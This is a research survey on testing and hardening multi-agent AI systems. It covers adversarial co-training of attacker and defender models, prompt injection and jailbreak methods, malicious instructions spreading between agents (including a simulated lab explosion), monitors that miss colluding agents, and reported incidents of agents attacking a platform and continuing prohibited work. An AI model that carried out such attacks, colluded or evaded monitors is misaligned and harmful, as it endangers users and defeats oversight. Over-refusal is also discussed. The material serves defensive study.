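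Ordinary experience may not reveal a team's weaknesses, so developers have to look for them. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) presents DisQ, a method that searches for situations in which honest teammates fail to cooperate, even without an attacker. DisQ applies to agents that estimate how much future reward each action will bring. Teammates that share a reward should estimate roughly the same total. If one estimates 100 and the other 20, at least one is wrong, and their actions may be about to conflict.

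DisQ adds up these differences over all pairs of agents in a possible starting situation. It runs a test only if the total is higher than in about 90% of ordinary situations. Calculating the total requires no simulation, so discarding unpromising tests takes little compute. A test counts as a failure if the team's reward is among the lowest 5% of rewards from random tests.

In one task, a listener has to find the right landmark using messages from a speaker that cannot move. When the two agents shared one network, DisQ combined with a genetic search found failures in 18.2% of its tests, compared with 5.0% for random testing. When each agent had its own network, the same combination found failures in 22.7% of its tests (1,008 of 4,444), compared with 5.0% for random testing (1,250 of 25,000).

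In a coin-collecting task, where the starting situation has little influence on the outcome, the method brought no improvement for agents with separate networks. For three agents that shared a network and had to spread out over three landmarks, random testing found fewer failures with DisQ than without it. The method also misses disagreements that arise later in an episode and mistakes on which all the agents agree. A developer needs access to the agents' internal estimates, which is realistic for the developer's own agents but not for those built by strangers.

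## Training attackers and defenders together

Anyone who can give a language-model agent text to read can attack it, and no developer can list every wording an attacker might try. A model trained on a fixed list of attacks may learn to recognise only those. Adversarial co-training replaces the list with a second model, the attacker, which learns to write prompts that make the first model misbehave. The first model, the defender, learns to withstand these prompts while still doing its task. Li and colleagues similarly alternated between training a StarCraft team and training an attacker, but their attacker moved a unit in the game instead of writing text.

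### The game and one round of training

Let x be the attacker's prompt, y the defender's response, and r(x, y) the score that a judge gives the response, which is negative if the response is unsafe. The objective has the same form as in worst-case training for teams, with πD as the defender's policy and πA as the attacker's:

maximise over πD the minimum over πA of the average of r(x, y).

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that a defender at the Nash equilibrium of this game is safe against every prompt. The defender can always refuse, which scores 0, so at equilibrium it averages at least 0. If its responses to some prompt averaged less than 0, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, so the two policies would not be in equilibrium. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) use a stricter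 equilibrium in *MAGIC*, in which the defender also responds optimally to prompts the attacker never sends, and this makes every possible response safe, not only safe on average. Training at best approximates such an equilibrium, and "safe" means that the judge, a fallible model, finds no harm.

Liu and colleagues call their method Self-RedTeam, after red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Each round starts with a seed prompt, a short, direct request that may be harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites it, either to disguise a harmful request or to make a harmless one look suspicious, and the defender responds to the new prompt. Both reason in private before writing, so neither sees the other's plan. The judge then decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the defender refused. The attacker earns points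 if the defender responds harmfully or refuses a harmless request, and the defender loses the same number. A policy-gradient step then updates both sides.

### AdvEvo-MARL: co-training for a team

Most work of this kind defends a single model. *AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead trained teams of three agents, built from Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and tested three layouts. In a chain, each agent sees only the message from the agent before it. In a tree, two agents exchange messages and a third summarises them into the final output. In a complete network, every agent communicates with every other.

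The tests covered three attacks, each aimed at a different part of the system. NetSafe compromises one randomly chosen agent by adding malicious traits to its profile. AutoInject inserts harmful text into the messages between agents. UserHijack alters the user's instructions before the team receives them.

Pan and colleagues first had to teach the attackers, since ordinary models have little knowledge of attacks and, as Wen and colleagues found, often refuse to help with them. They collected 1,000 harmful requests from public datasets and rewrote them using known jailbreaks, ways of wording a prompt so that a model does what its developer trained it to refuse. A reasoning model then wrote out steps that could lead from each request to its disguised version. The attackers learned to imitate the examples that remained after filtering, about 4,000 in all. Because of this warm-up, the defenders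 don't start by training against trivial attacks.

In the main stage, attackers and defenders learned at the same time, with mathematics problems as the team's ordinary work. Leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting, a defender's reward is

α · safety + β · task,

where each term is +1 for success and −1 for failure. The weights α and β were 1 and 0.5 in the first half of training and 0.5 and 1 in the second. The attackers received the safety term with its sign reversed. Pan and colleagues scored each defender's own response as well as the team's final output. With the final output alone, an agent that gave in to an attack would still earn the full reward whenever its teammates kept the result harmless.

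Each agent's learning signal is its reward minus the average reward of its group in that episode. If three defenders earn 1.5, 1.5 and −0.5, the average is 0.83, so training encourages what the first two did and discourages what the third did. Training was steadier with this shared average than without it. However, under the formula as written, if an attack fools all three defenders equally, they learn nothing from the episode because each reward equals the average.

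The table gives the 7-billion-parameter models' attack success rate, the share of cases in which the team's final output was harmful. In the self-checking defence, each agent examines its input before responding. In the inspector defence, an extra agent monitors and corrects all messages. The last column gives the co-trained team's contagion rate, the share of agents that behaved unsafely at any point. The AutoInject and UserHijack figures are averages over three sets of tasks.

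| Attack and layout | No defence | Self-checking | Inspector | AdvEvo-MARL | AdvEvo-MARL, contagion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetSafe, chain | 21.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 19.1% |
| NetSafe, tree | 16.8% | 38.6% | 8.9% | 6.9% | 24.4% |
| NetSafe, complete | 33.7% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| AutoInject, chain | 14.0% | 13.8% | 1.9% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| AutoInject, tree | 30.6% | 14.7% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
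| AutoInject, complete | 29.9% | 17.7% | 4.9% | 3.8% | 27.1% |
| UserHijack, chain | 21.9% | 15.7% | 8.6% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| UserHijack, tree | 30.1% | 25.5% | 8.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| UserHijack, complete | 30.8% | 34.0% | 14.3% | 10.9% | 35.0% |

Co-training reduced attack success in every row and needs no extra agent when the system runs. But its lead over the inspector was small in several rows, and the inspector sometimes did better with the 3-billion-parameter models. For instance, against NetSafe in a chain, attack success was 2.0% with the inspector and 6.9% with co-training.

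The contagion rates are less reassuring. Pan and colleagues write that contagion stayed below 35% throughout, but their results reach 50.4% for the smaller models in the complete network. The team often gave a harmless final answer even though some of its members had misbehaved along the way. That may be acceptable if the team only produces text, but if members can send emails or delete files as they work, they could do harm before the team gives its final answer.

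The team's performance on ordinary tasks fell little, if at all. Pan and colleagues tested it on competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science questions. The smaller models lost at most 3 percentage points of accuracy. The larger ones improved on all three subjects, by up to 3.67 points, though they had trained only on mathematics. The mathematics test has 60 questions, so one more correct answer adds 1.67 points.

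Defenders trained against attackers that were also learning did about 12% better against NetSafe than defenders trained on a fixed pool of attacks, but only slightly better in the other two scenarios. Defenders trained as a team also did about 12% better against NetSafe than defenders trained individually. This supports training the team together, at least when one of its members turns malicious.

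### Three methods that defend one model

Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues, first released in June 2025), MAGIC and AgentSafeEvo each train a single defender, so their results don't show what happens when a compromised teammate is part of the conversation. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) leaves collaborating agents to future work.

| Method | Attacker and defender | What it defends |
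|---|---|---|
| AdvEvo-MARL | Separate models, trained at the same time | Three agents exchanging text |
| Self-RedTeam | One model in both roles | One model's text responses |
| MAGIC | Separate models, updated in turn | One model's text responses |
| AgentSafeEvo | Separate models, trained at the same time | One agent's use of tools |

Using one model for both attack and defense takes less compute, and the model can use what it learns about attacking when it defends. But Wen and colleagues argue that training for the two roles pushes the same parameters in opposite directions. In their tests, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters gave harmful responses to 36.5% of the disguised requests in WildGuardTest, a standard safety test. That fell to 25.5% after training with Self-RedTeam, which shares one model, and to 2.3% with MAGIC, which uses separate models. The comparison doesn't isolate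 the effect of separate models, because MAGIC also gives its attacker a warm-up and uses a different judge.

An attacker has more ways to target an agent that uses tools. In AgentSafeEvo, the attacker constructs a whole task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results the tools return, and can hide malicious content in any of them. The defender then works through the task over several steps. If it fails in the same way on every attempt, no attempt scores above average, so there is nothing to reinforce and the defender learns nothing from the task. In training both models, Wang and colleagues therefore give more weight to tasks on which the defender's results vary from one attempt to the next.

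The researchers compared the original Qwen3-8B model with two trained versions, one of which faced an attacker whose training stopped after the warm-up.

| Test | Original | Fixed attacker | AgentSafeEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, attack success | 49.1% | 31.0% | 17.8% |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 22.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| AgentDojo, tasks completed under attack | 53.6% | 61.4% | 66.5% |
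| ToolHop, accuracy on ordinary tool tasks | 21.8% | 39.4% | 48.0% |
| BFCL-V3, accuracy in calling functions | 66.1% | 66.7% | 66.0% |

Letting the attacker learn lowered attack success on Agent-SafetyBench from 31.0% to 22.9%, and weighting the tasks lowered it further to 17.8%. On AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection, training against the fixed attacker worked almost as well. The improvement on ToolHop suggests that training on the attacker's tasks also improved tool use.

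### How a reward for safety alone teaches refusal

A defender that refuses every request suffers no successful attacks but is useless, as Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving Defense*. Training has produced this failure, known as over-refusal. When Liu and colleagues tested an earlier defence, LLM-LAT, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it stopped nearly all harmful responses, but the share of harmless requests the model complied with fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

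Self-RedTeam and MAGIC both reward the defender for refusing harmful requests and penalise it for refusing harmless ones. This works only if training includes harmless requests. Suppose the defender gains 1 point for a harmless response and loses 1 for a harmful one, and also gains 1 for correctly refusing or complying and loses 1 for choosing wrongly. If all the requests are harmful, a defender that always refuses earns 2 points per request, as much as one that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If half the requests are harmless, the defender that always refuses earns 0 on those and averages 1 point per request, while the one that can tell them apart still averages 2.

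Both methods therefore draw half their seed prompts from harmless requests. Liu and colleagues also reward the attacker for keeping the seed's intent, so that harmless requests stay harmless after rewriting. They mix in ordinary fine-tuning on helpful responses because these rewards can still make the model worse at conversation.

Wen and colleagues' comparisons suggest that the learning attacker in their method, MAGIC, does more to prevent over-refusal than to block attacks. They trained one defender on plain harmful requests without an attacker. It gave harmful responses to 12.7% of the harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests, compared with 19.8% for full MAGIC. But it complied with only 49.6% of harmless requests worded to look suspicious, compared with 96.8% for MAGIC and 99.2% for the untrained model. In a larger MAGIC model, with 14 billion parameters, however,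 compliance with another set of harmless requests fell from 93.6% to 88.8%.

For agents that have a task to complete, the task reward discourages refusal, and its size relative to the safety reward matters. The table shows a defender's rewards, excluding those for formatting, in AdvEvo-MARL, AgentSafeEvo and CoER, a method for tool-using agents (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, *CoER*, 2026).

| Outcome | AdvEvo-MARL, first half | AdvEvo-MARL, second half | AgentSafeEvo | CoER |
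|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, task done | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Safe, task not done | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Unsafe, task done | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Unsafe, task not done | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −1 |

All of these rewards rank a safe, finished task highest, but they differ on what comes second. In the second half of AdvEvo-MARL's training, an agent that solves the problem but does harm earns more than one that stays safe but fails. AgentSafeEvo rewards these two outcomes equally, though it counts refusing an entirely harmful request as finishing the task. In CoER, finishing the task never makes up for a successful attack, and the small penalty of 0.2 still gives the agent a reason to keep working. CoER's ordering is probably the best of the three for an agent that can take irreversible actions.

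### When the trained attacker is weak

A low attack success rate at the end of co-training can mean that the defender is strong or that its attacker is weak. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC's attacker on four models it had not trained against. After 300 training steps, it succeeded 14.3% of the time on average, while an untrained attacker succeeded 33.5% of the time. Against MAGIC's own defender, the trained attacker succeeded 3.8% of the time, the untrained one 10.5%, and one from Yu and colleagues' method 16.3%. Testing with MAGIC's attacker alone would therefore have underestimated the risk about fourfold.

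The likely cause is that attackers settle on a few tricks that work and stop exploring. In a co-training experiment in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), 83–88% of the attacks in the last iterations began with the same opening. The share was about as high when the defender stayed fixed, so training the defender did not make the attacks more varied, though each update to it was small. Liu and colleagues found that training the defender helped more. An attacker trained against a fixed model used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in Self-RedTeam, where the defender also learned. The quality of successful attacks can also fall. Over three rounds in *CHASE* (2026), the attacker got past the defender more often, but the harmful responses it obtained became less convincing, with their average rating falling from 4.79 to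 2.38 out of 5.

One remedy is to reward variety directly. Yu and colleagues divide attacks into 120 types, by harm and style, and give the attacker a bonus for types it has rarely used. Their attacker succeeded 67.7% of the time against the four unfamiliar models, but only 5.3% of the time against their own defender, compared with 10.3% for the untrained attacker. They take the low figure as a sign of a strong defence. It also suggests that the defender had learned to resist its training partner's attacks better than attacks in general.

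Another remedy is to train at a larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker at OpenAI with about as much computing power as the company's largest reinforcement learning runs after pretraining. The attacker faced varied defenders, which earned rewards for resisting attacks and completing their tasks. It could test drafts on a defender before submitting an attack, and attacks that broke the rules of the scenario earned no reward. In scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection contest, it found more working attacks than human red-teamers did. OpenAI used the attacker to train GPT-5.6 and reports that, on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, this model failed one sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. Wallace and colleagues nonetheless write that robustness "remains far from solved".

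### When training goes in circles

Two learners can also cycle through the same strategies without improving overall, as in rock-paper-scissors. The attacker drops a trick that has stopped working, the defender gradually forgets how to block it, and the trick works again. Each side keeps beating the other's latest version, so the training scores don't reveal the problem.

The usual remedy is to keep old opponents in training, as Piche and colleagues did with earlier versions of their negotiators. *ROMANCE*, an earlier method for cooperative teams that *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes, kept a varied population of attackers for a similar purpose. Yu and colleagues store successful attacks and estimate how likely each one is to work again. If an attack has worked s times and failed f times, the estimate is

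(1 + s) / (2 + s + f),

which is 2/3 after one success. Both counts shrink by a set percentage every round, so old evidence gradually loses its influence, and the attacks that seem most dangerous come up most often in training. In their tests, attackers from earlier rounds succeeded against later defenders at most 1.88% of the time.

In CoER, Zhang and colleagues kept past versions of both the attacker and the defender, so that each had to cope with different opponents. Prompt injections succeeded 41.3% of the time against the original model, 28.1% after co-training without past opponents and 25.8% with them. The researchers then made a much larger gain by running the trained attackers against two stronger models and fine-tuning the defender on 5,760 of the resulting demonstrations, mostly of tasks those models had completed safely under attack. Attack success fell to 0.2%, and the share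 of tasks completed safely rose from 54.8% to 76.2%. In this case the attackers helped more by producing hard examples than by training alongside the defender. The attacker in that test could revise its injections during a task, but it was not retrained against the finished defender.

### Attackers who adapt to the finished defence

Published defences have a poor record against attackers who study them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Three of the 12 defences involved training the model on examples of attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. They used reinforcement learning, automated search and a contest with over 500 human participants.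 They argue that a defence is not robust if any of these methods defeats it.

This record counts most against defences that prepare for attacks collected in advance, a weakness co-training tries to remove. Nasr and colleagues note that, in image recognition, meaningful robustness has come only from training in which the attacks keep adapting to the model. It is still unclear whether this holds for language models, and the results so far are mixed. In AgentSafeEvo, the final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the original model and 49.8% of the time against the final defender. This is a large improvement, but the defender still failed about half the time against an attacker that had adapted to it.

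Defenders trained on single prompts are also weak against attacks spread over several messages. An attacker that could try ten such strategies for each harmful request succeeded at least once on 94.9% of requests against the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. This fell to 85.4% after training with MAGIC and 79.1% after training with Yu and colleagues' method. Liu and colleagues report that multi-message attacks succeeded 62–80% of the time against their trained Qwen models.

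A team of agents like Pan and colleagues' should be tested against a new attacker that trains against the frozen agents, as Piche and colleagues did. Pan and colleagues instead used existing collections of harmful prompts. Their low attack success rates show that the defence carries over to known attacks, but not that it would withstand an attacker who studies the team. Even a passing result would soon be out of date. Le and colleagues object that co-training has to start again whenever the underlying model changes or a new kind of attack appears, and they propose storing lessons from past failures in the agent's memory instead.

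## How far agents should trust messages from other agents

Agents in a team work together by acting on one another's messages. A programming agent changes its code when a reviewing agent asks it to, and a laboratory agent starts an experiment when the managing agent assigns it. A malicious instruction can arrive the same way and look like any other request from a teammate. An agent that ignored its teammates would be safe from such instructions but useless to the team. Developers can use adversarial training to change a model's weights and make it harder to fool. They can also influence how much an agent trusts its teammates through the agent's instructions, its memory and the structure of the team.

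### When a malicious message spreads

Suppose a corrupted agent sends a malicious request to four others. Each accepts it with probability 0.4, and each that accepts sends it to four more. Every case then leads on average to

4 × 0.4 = 1.6

new cases, so the infection grows, and the fifth round of forwarding alone corrupts about 10 agents. If the probability of acceptance is 0.2, each case leads to only 0.8 new ones. The infection then dies out after reaching five agents on average, including the first. The dividing line is an acceptance probability of 0.25, at which each case just replaces itself.

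Individual outbreaks vary around these averages. At 0.4, the infection still has about a 23% chance of dying out, usually because few of the first recipients happen to accept. At 0.2, a short outbreak can still reach the one agent that can do serious damage.

Lowering acceptance harms cooperation less when agents can tell malicious requests from useful ones. If they become equally wary of all requests, halving their acceptance of malicious ones also halves their acceptance of useful ones, say from 90% to 45%. If they can recognise the malicious ones, they may still accept nearly all the rest. A designer could also leave the agents as trusting as before and let each contact only two others, since 2 × 0.4 is also 0.8, but the team would lose half its lines of communication.

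### Warnings and vaccines in a simulated laboratory

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured both the protection and its drawbacks. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents that could message one another and run code. Atlas managed the project, and Deng programmed the laboratory robot. Each simulation began with an ordinary research task. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent a malicious prompt to a randomly chosen agent other than Atlas and Deng. They excluded Atlas because of its authority, and Deng because it would probably have obeyed at once without spreading the prompt. All 12 prompts were designed to make the laboratory mix chemicals that would explode, and one presented the mixture as an emergency safety measure.

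In one run without defences, an agent called Faraday received the prompt and told Curie to drop everything for an urgent job. Curie told Atlas, the laboratory's legitimate manager. Atlas told Deng to prepare the robot, and Deng ran the code that caused the explosion. The agents reworded the order as they passed it on, so a filter that looked for copies of the original text would have missed it.

Peigné and colleagues tried four defences, applying each to every agent. Two were warnings in the agents' standing instructions. The passive warning told them to beware of suspicious messages, and the active one also told them to work against the spread of malicious instructions. The other two were "vaccines", false memories in which the agent had received a malicious request and handled it safely. In the passive vaccine the agent refused the request, and in the active one it also alerted the other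 agents. Neither the warnings nor the vaccines mentioned explosions; one vaccine was about a request to send the laboratory's microscope to a certain address.

The researchers ran 36 simulations for each combination of model and defence, and defined robustness as the share that ended without an explosion. They measured cooperation by adding a defence to 30 agents in the middle of ordinary work and giving each one unusual but harmless requests. The table shows robustness first, then acceptance of the harmless requests, both in per cent.

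| Model | No defence | Passive warning | Active warning | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.1 / 91.7 | 72.2 / 80.0 | 66.7 / 87.8 | 94.4 / 97.2 | 80.6 / 95.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1 / 64.4 | 100 / 29.4 | 100 / 42.8 | 94.4 / 63.9 | 91.7 / 62.8 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 80.6 / 97.8 | 94.4 / 68.3 | 91.7 / 74.4 | 77.8 / 96.7 | 97.2 / 97.2 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 80.6 / 91.7 | 100 / 26.1 | 100 / 16.7 | 100 / 91.7 | 94.4 / 92.2 |
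| GPT-4o mini | 50.0 / 92.2 | 69.4 / 63.9 | 80.6 / 77.8 | 50.0 / 91.1 | 86.1 / 90.6 |
| Average | 76.7 / 87.1 | 87.2 / 52.3 | 87.8 / 60.7 | 83.3 / 87.5 | 90.0 / 87.6 |

The average acceptance rates differ slightly from the means of the five models listed, probably because that experiment covered a sixth model.

Only the warnings carried a security tax. They made the laboratory about as robust as the active vaccine did, but they cut acceptance of harmless requests by 26 to 35 percentage points, while the vaccines left it unchanged. The term has since taken on a broader meaning. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the multi-agent security tax as a drawback of stronger coordination controls and monitoring, neither of which Peigné and colleagues tested. A likely reason for the vaccines' advantage is that they give the agent examples of malicious requests, whereas an agent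 given only a warning has to guess what a malicious request looks like and guesses too broadly.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. With the August version of GPT-4o, either warning prevented every explosion, but the agents then refused most harmless requests. The passive vaccine also prevented every explosion, without reducing acceptance of harmless requests. The same vaccine did not help GPT-4o mini, and the warnings made GPT-3.5 Turbo both less robust and less cooperative. A warier model is also not always more robust. Without any defence, GPT-4 Turbo accepted far fewer harmless requests than GPT-3.5 Turbo but was equally robust.

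Whether a warning is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. The active warning prevented about 11 explosions per 100 attacks and led agents to reject about 26 more of every 100 unusual harmless requests. If there is one attack for every 1,000 such requests, the laboratory loses roughly 2,400 useful requests for each explosion it prevents. That loss may be justified to prevent an explosion, but it is hardly justified to prevent a misdirected parcel.

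Peigné and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier and simple attacks that did not adapt to the defences. Their cooperation test recorded how single agents answered single requests, so it doesn't show how much research the laboratory would have completed. A vaccinated agent might accept requests as readily as before but spend time sending colleagues false alarms.

### Containing an outbreak and restoring infected agents

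Other defences aim to cure agents after they become infected. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence against Gu and colleagues' doctored image, which can spread through a population of agents that chat in pairs. Each agent keeps an album of images and chooses which to discuss by how well it matches the conversation. The attacker designs the doctored image to match better than any other, so infected agents keep choosing it and passing it on.

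Wu and colleagues start from an equation for the share r of agents that carry the infection:

dr/dt = βr(1 − r)/2 − γr,

where β is the probability that an infected agent infects its partner, and γ is the probability that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The 2 appears because only half the agents send images in each round. If β is less than 2γ, the infection dies out. Otherwise it settles at a share of 1 − 2γ/β. With β at 0.4 and γ at 0.1, for example, half the agents stay infected, but if γ rises above 0.2, the infection disappears without any agent becoming less trusting.

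Cowpox raises the recovery rate by changing only a few agents, which helps when the defender doesn't control the rest. In each of these agents, a language model inspects the agent's answers. When an answer looks malicious, the agent produces a cure, an image that leads to normal answers but matches the conversation even better than the infected image does. Other agents then choose the cure and pass it on, which restores infected agents and protects healthy ones until they delete it from their albums. Wu and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the system, that the infection vanishes if the cure converts infected agents faster than the infection converts cured ones.

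The cure spreads because agents accept what others send them, so making every agent less likely to accept messages could slow the cure along with the infection. Cowpox also depends on the inspector detecting the attack, so an instruction that leads to harm through normal-looking answers would not trigger the cure.

Agents that use tools need to reject an unsafe plan before they act on it, and this is harder when the plan looks like work in progress. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying et al., 2026) tested this with 20 scenarios in which agents could take prohibited actions. On normal tasks, agents took such actions in 0–5% of cases. When they were told only to continue a task that another agent appeared to have begun in a prohibited way, the rate rose to 40–95%, depending on the model. This was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when a user asked for the same harm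 directly. Training a model to refuse harmful requests from users may therefore do little to stop it from continuing harmful work that another agent appears to have started.

These researchers wrote the unsafe histories with a modified model and inserted them directly, so the experiment measures how agents respond to exposure, not how often it happens. Something similar happened outside the laboratory when OpenAI agents attacking the AI platform Hugging Face coordinated through an unauthorised message board. According to an independent investigation cited by Wu, Ying and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that agents used exploits others had posted there, and that there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. Shapira's *Agents of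 Chaos* documents a two-week trial in which twenty researchers dealt with live agents. Agents obeyed people other than their owners, and unsafe behaviour passed from one agent to another.

Developers can also cut links that agents don't need. Wu, Ying and colleagues examined software for testing agents in parallel, where each agent is supposed to work alone. In one widely available program, the default settings put separate agents on a shared network, and the researchers could pass fresh data from one agent's environment to another's. Turning off the receiving environment's network blocked the transfer, but local work there could continue. Measures like this don't prevent useful collaboration, because the agents were never meant to collaborate.

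### Benchmarks that score collaboration and security together

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for varying the attack, the defence or the team's structure while holding the rest fixed. It compares four defences. The first is a security warning in the agents' instructions. The second is a monitor, a separate model that judges each action on its own. The third is a guardian, which works like a monitor but also takes earlier actions into account. The fourth is the dual-model defence, in which an isolated model reads the output of tools and gives the working agent a cleaned-up summary. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in a web browser and in a shared coding project.

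| Defence | Harmful user requests, browser | One compromised agent, coding | Two colluding agents, coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 72% | 30% |
| Warning | 7% | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor | 10% | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian | 9% | 12% | 34% |
| Dual model | 9% | 48% | 24% |

Only the monitor and the guardian clearly reduced the harm from a compromised agent. No defence had a measurable effect on collusion, since each colluding agent's actions can look harmless on their own. The warning worked well against harmful user requests but not against a compromised agent. Warnings had helped in the chemistry laboratory because the agents that received them could still refuse the malicious request, whereas in the coding task the attacker already controlled an agent that could do the damage itself.

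The defences also disrupted ordinary work in different ways. The dual-model defence lowered the team's resolution rate on coding issues by 9.2 percentage points, presumably because the summaries left out details the agents needed. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents tried again and completed about as many tasks as before. When Hagag and colleagues made the monitor lenient enough to avoid these false alarms, a compromised agent's success rate rose from 12% to 30%. All their attacks followed fixed templates, so the results probably overstate the protection against an attacker that adapts.

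A team's structure also changes the risk. In ORBIT's browser tasks, Qwen3-235B complied with 17% of harmful requests when it worked alone and 36% when an orchestrator divided the work among several copies. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that no structure was safe in every environment, and that the safest structure in one environment was the riskiest in another.

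ORBIT's coding agents belong to one team, but personal assistants often have to work with agents that serve other people. *WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 124 tasks, such as agreeing on a sale or booking a trip for several travellers. Each agent can read only its owner's files and has to get everything else from the other agents. Every task comes in five versions, one without an attack and four with different attacks, which are meant to derail the joint plan, plant false evidence, extract private information, or get an action through without valid approval. Task success and attack success are scored separately. A language model judges whether an attack succeeded by looking for actual harm and a clear link between that harm and the attack.

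| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.3% | 46.6% | 3.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 51.6% | 30.5% | 40.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4% | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.7% | 15.1% | 51.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 20.2% | 10.3% | 32.9% |

Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most tasks and suffered the fewest successful attacks, so a model can be useful to other agents without being gullible. But a low rate of successful attacks is weak evidence of good judgement on its own, because an agent that gets little done has fewer chances to do harm. Kimi K2 Thinking resisted more attacks than Kimi K2.5, yet it completed only a tenth of its tasks under attack.

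Across all eight models tested, Wang, Yuan and colleagues judged 3,743 attacks. The agents completed the task and avoided the harm in only 640 of them. In another 1,951 cases they avoided the harm but failed the task, so about three quarters of the attacks that failed still left the work undone. In 117 cases they completed the task and did the harm as well, which a test of task success alone would have counted as good work. (The counts that the paper gives for each model add up to 3,302 attacks, with the same number of successes, so the true share of unfinished tasks may differ somewhat.)

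In several sales tasks run with Claude Opus 4.7, agents read a false notice about the price, rejected it and still closed the deal at a legitimate price. In a travel task with the same model, the organising agent refused to use a forged approval number and collected new consents from the travellers, but then submitted the booking with the approval field empty, even though it needed approval.

### Liars, majorities and scattered evidence

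Agents also pass each other facts, which can be false even when the message contains no instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on whether Claude models notice false reports. A listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on four scripted scouts, each reporting on part of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict honest scouts' reports.

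Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. One trusted everyone and averaged the reports, while the other ignored the lying scout once two others had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second rule. As that scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept making the right choice about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. Distrusting all four scouts equally would not have helped a listener, because it had no other source of information, so it had to remember which scouts had been wrong.

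Comparing reports in this way gives more weight to the majority view, which can be a mistake when one agent knows something the others don't. In a second experiment, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as job candidates or properties, and then voted. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and together these favoured the right one. A single agent that received all the facts chose correctly almost every time. In groups of Mythos 5 agents, the majority voted for the right option in about 85% of 400 discussions, compared with 17–36% for groups of the other models.

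These groups can fail because an agent with a decisive fact doesn't mention it or doesn't press the point, or because the others discount it once they agree with each other. Only the last is a failure of trust, and more trusting listeners would not help if nobody shared the fact. Anthropic doesn't report how often each failure occurred.

A small calculation shows why the number of agents on each side can mislead. Suppose a report favours the right one of two equally likely options with probability 0.8, which gives odds of 4 to 1. Three independent reports against one give odds of

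4³ : 4 = 16 : 1

in favour of the majority. But if the three agents only repeat the same document, they provide one piece of evidence between them, and the odds are even. If the lone dissenter also has better evidence, which is right 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 4 in the dissenter's favour.

Agreement among agents that run on the same model is weak evidence that they are right, because they tend to make the same choices without consulting one another. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared software project the same name. In another, agents that shared a limited computing system all decided to submit jobs automatically at high speed. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

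Anthropic did not test what happens when the same agents become more suspicious. It argues that no single level of trust can fix both problems, because more scepticism helps against the lying scout but makes agents less likely to listen to a lone dissenter with decisive evidence. The experiments are consistent with this, but Mythos 5 did best in both, so a more capable model can improve on one problem without getting worse on the other. The closest direct evidence on suspicion comes from Peigné and colleagues' laboratory, where a general warning made most models more robust but made all of them less willing to accept harmless requests.

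### Cooperation against outsiders and conflict without enemies

Anthropic also looked at what agents gain by communicating. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. Those running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266, while agents that worked separately found 21. The group used about four times as much text and could search more widely. Within the same parts of the code, the two approaches found about as many flaws per unit of text. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so communication mainly helped agents to specialise and search in different places.

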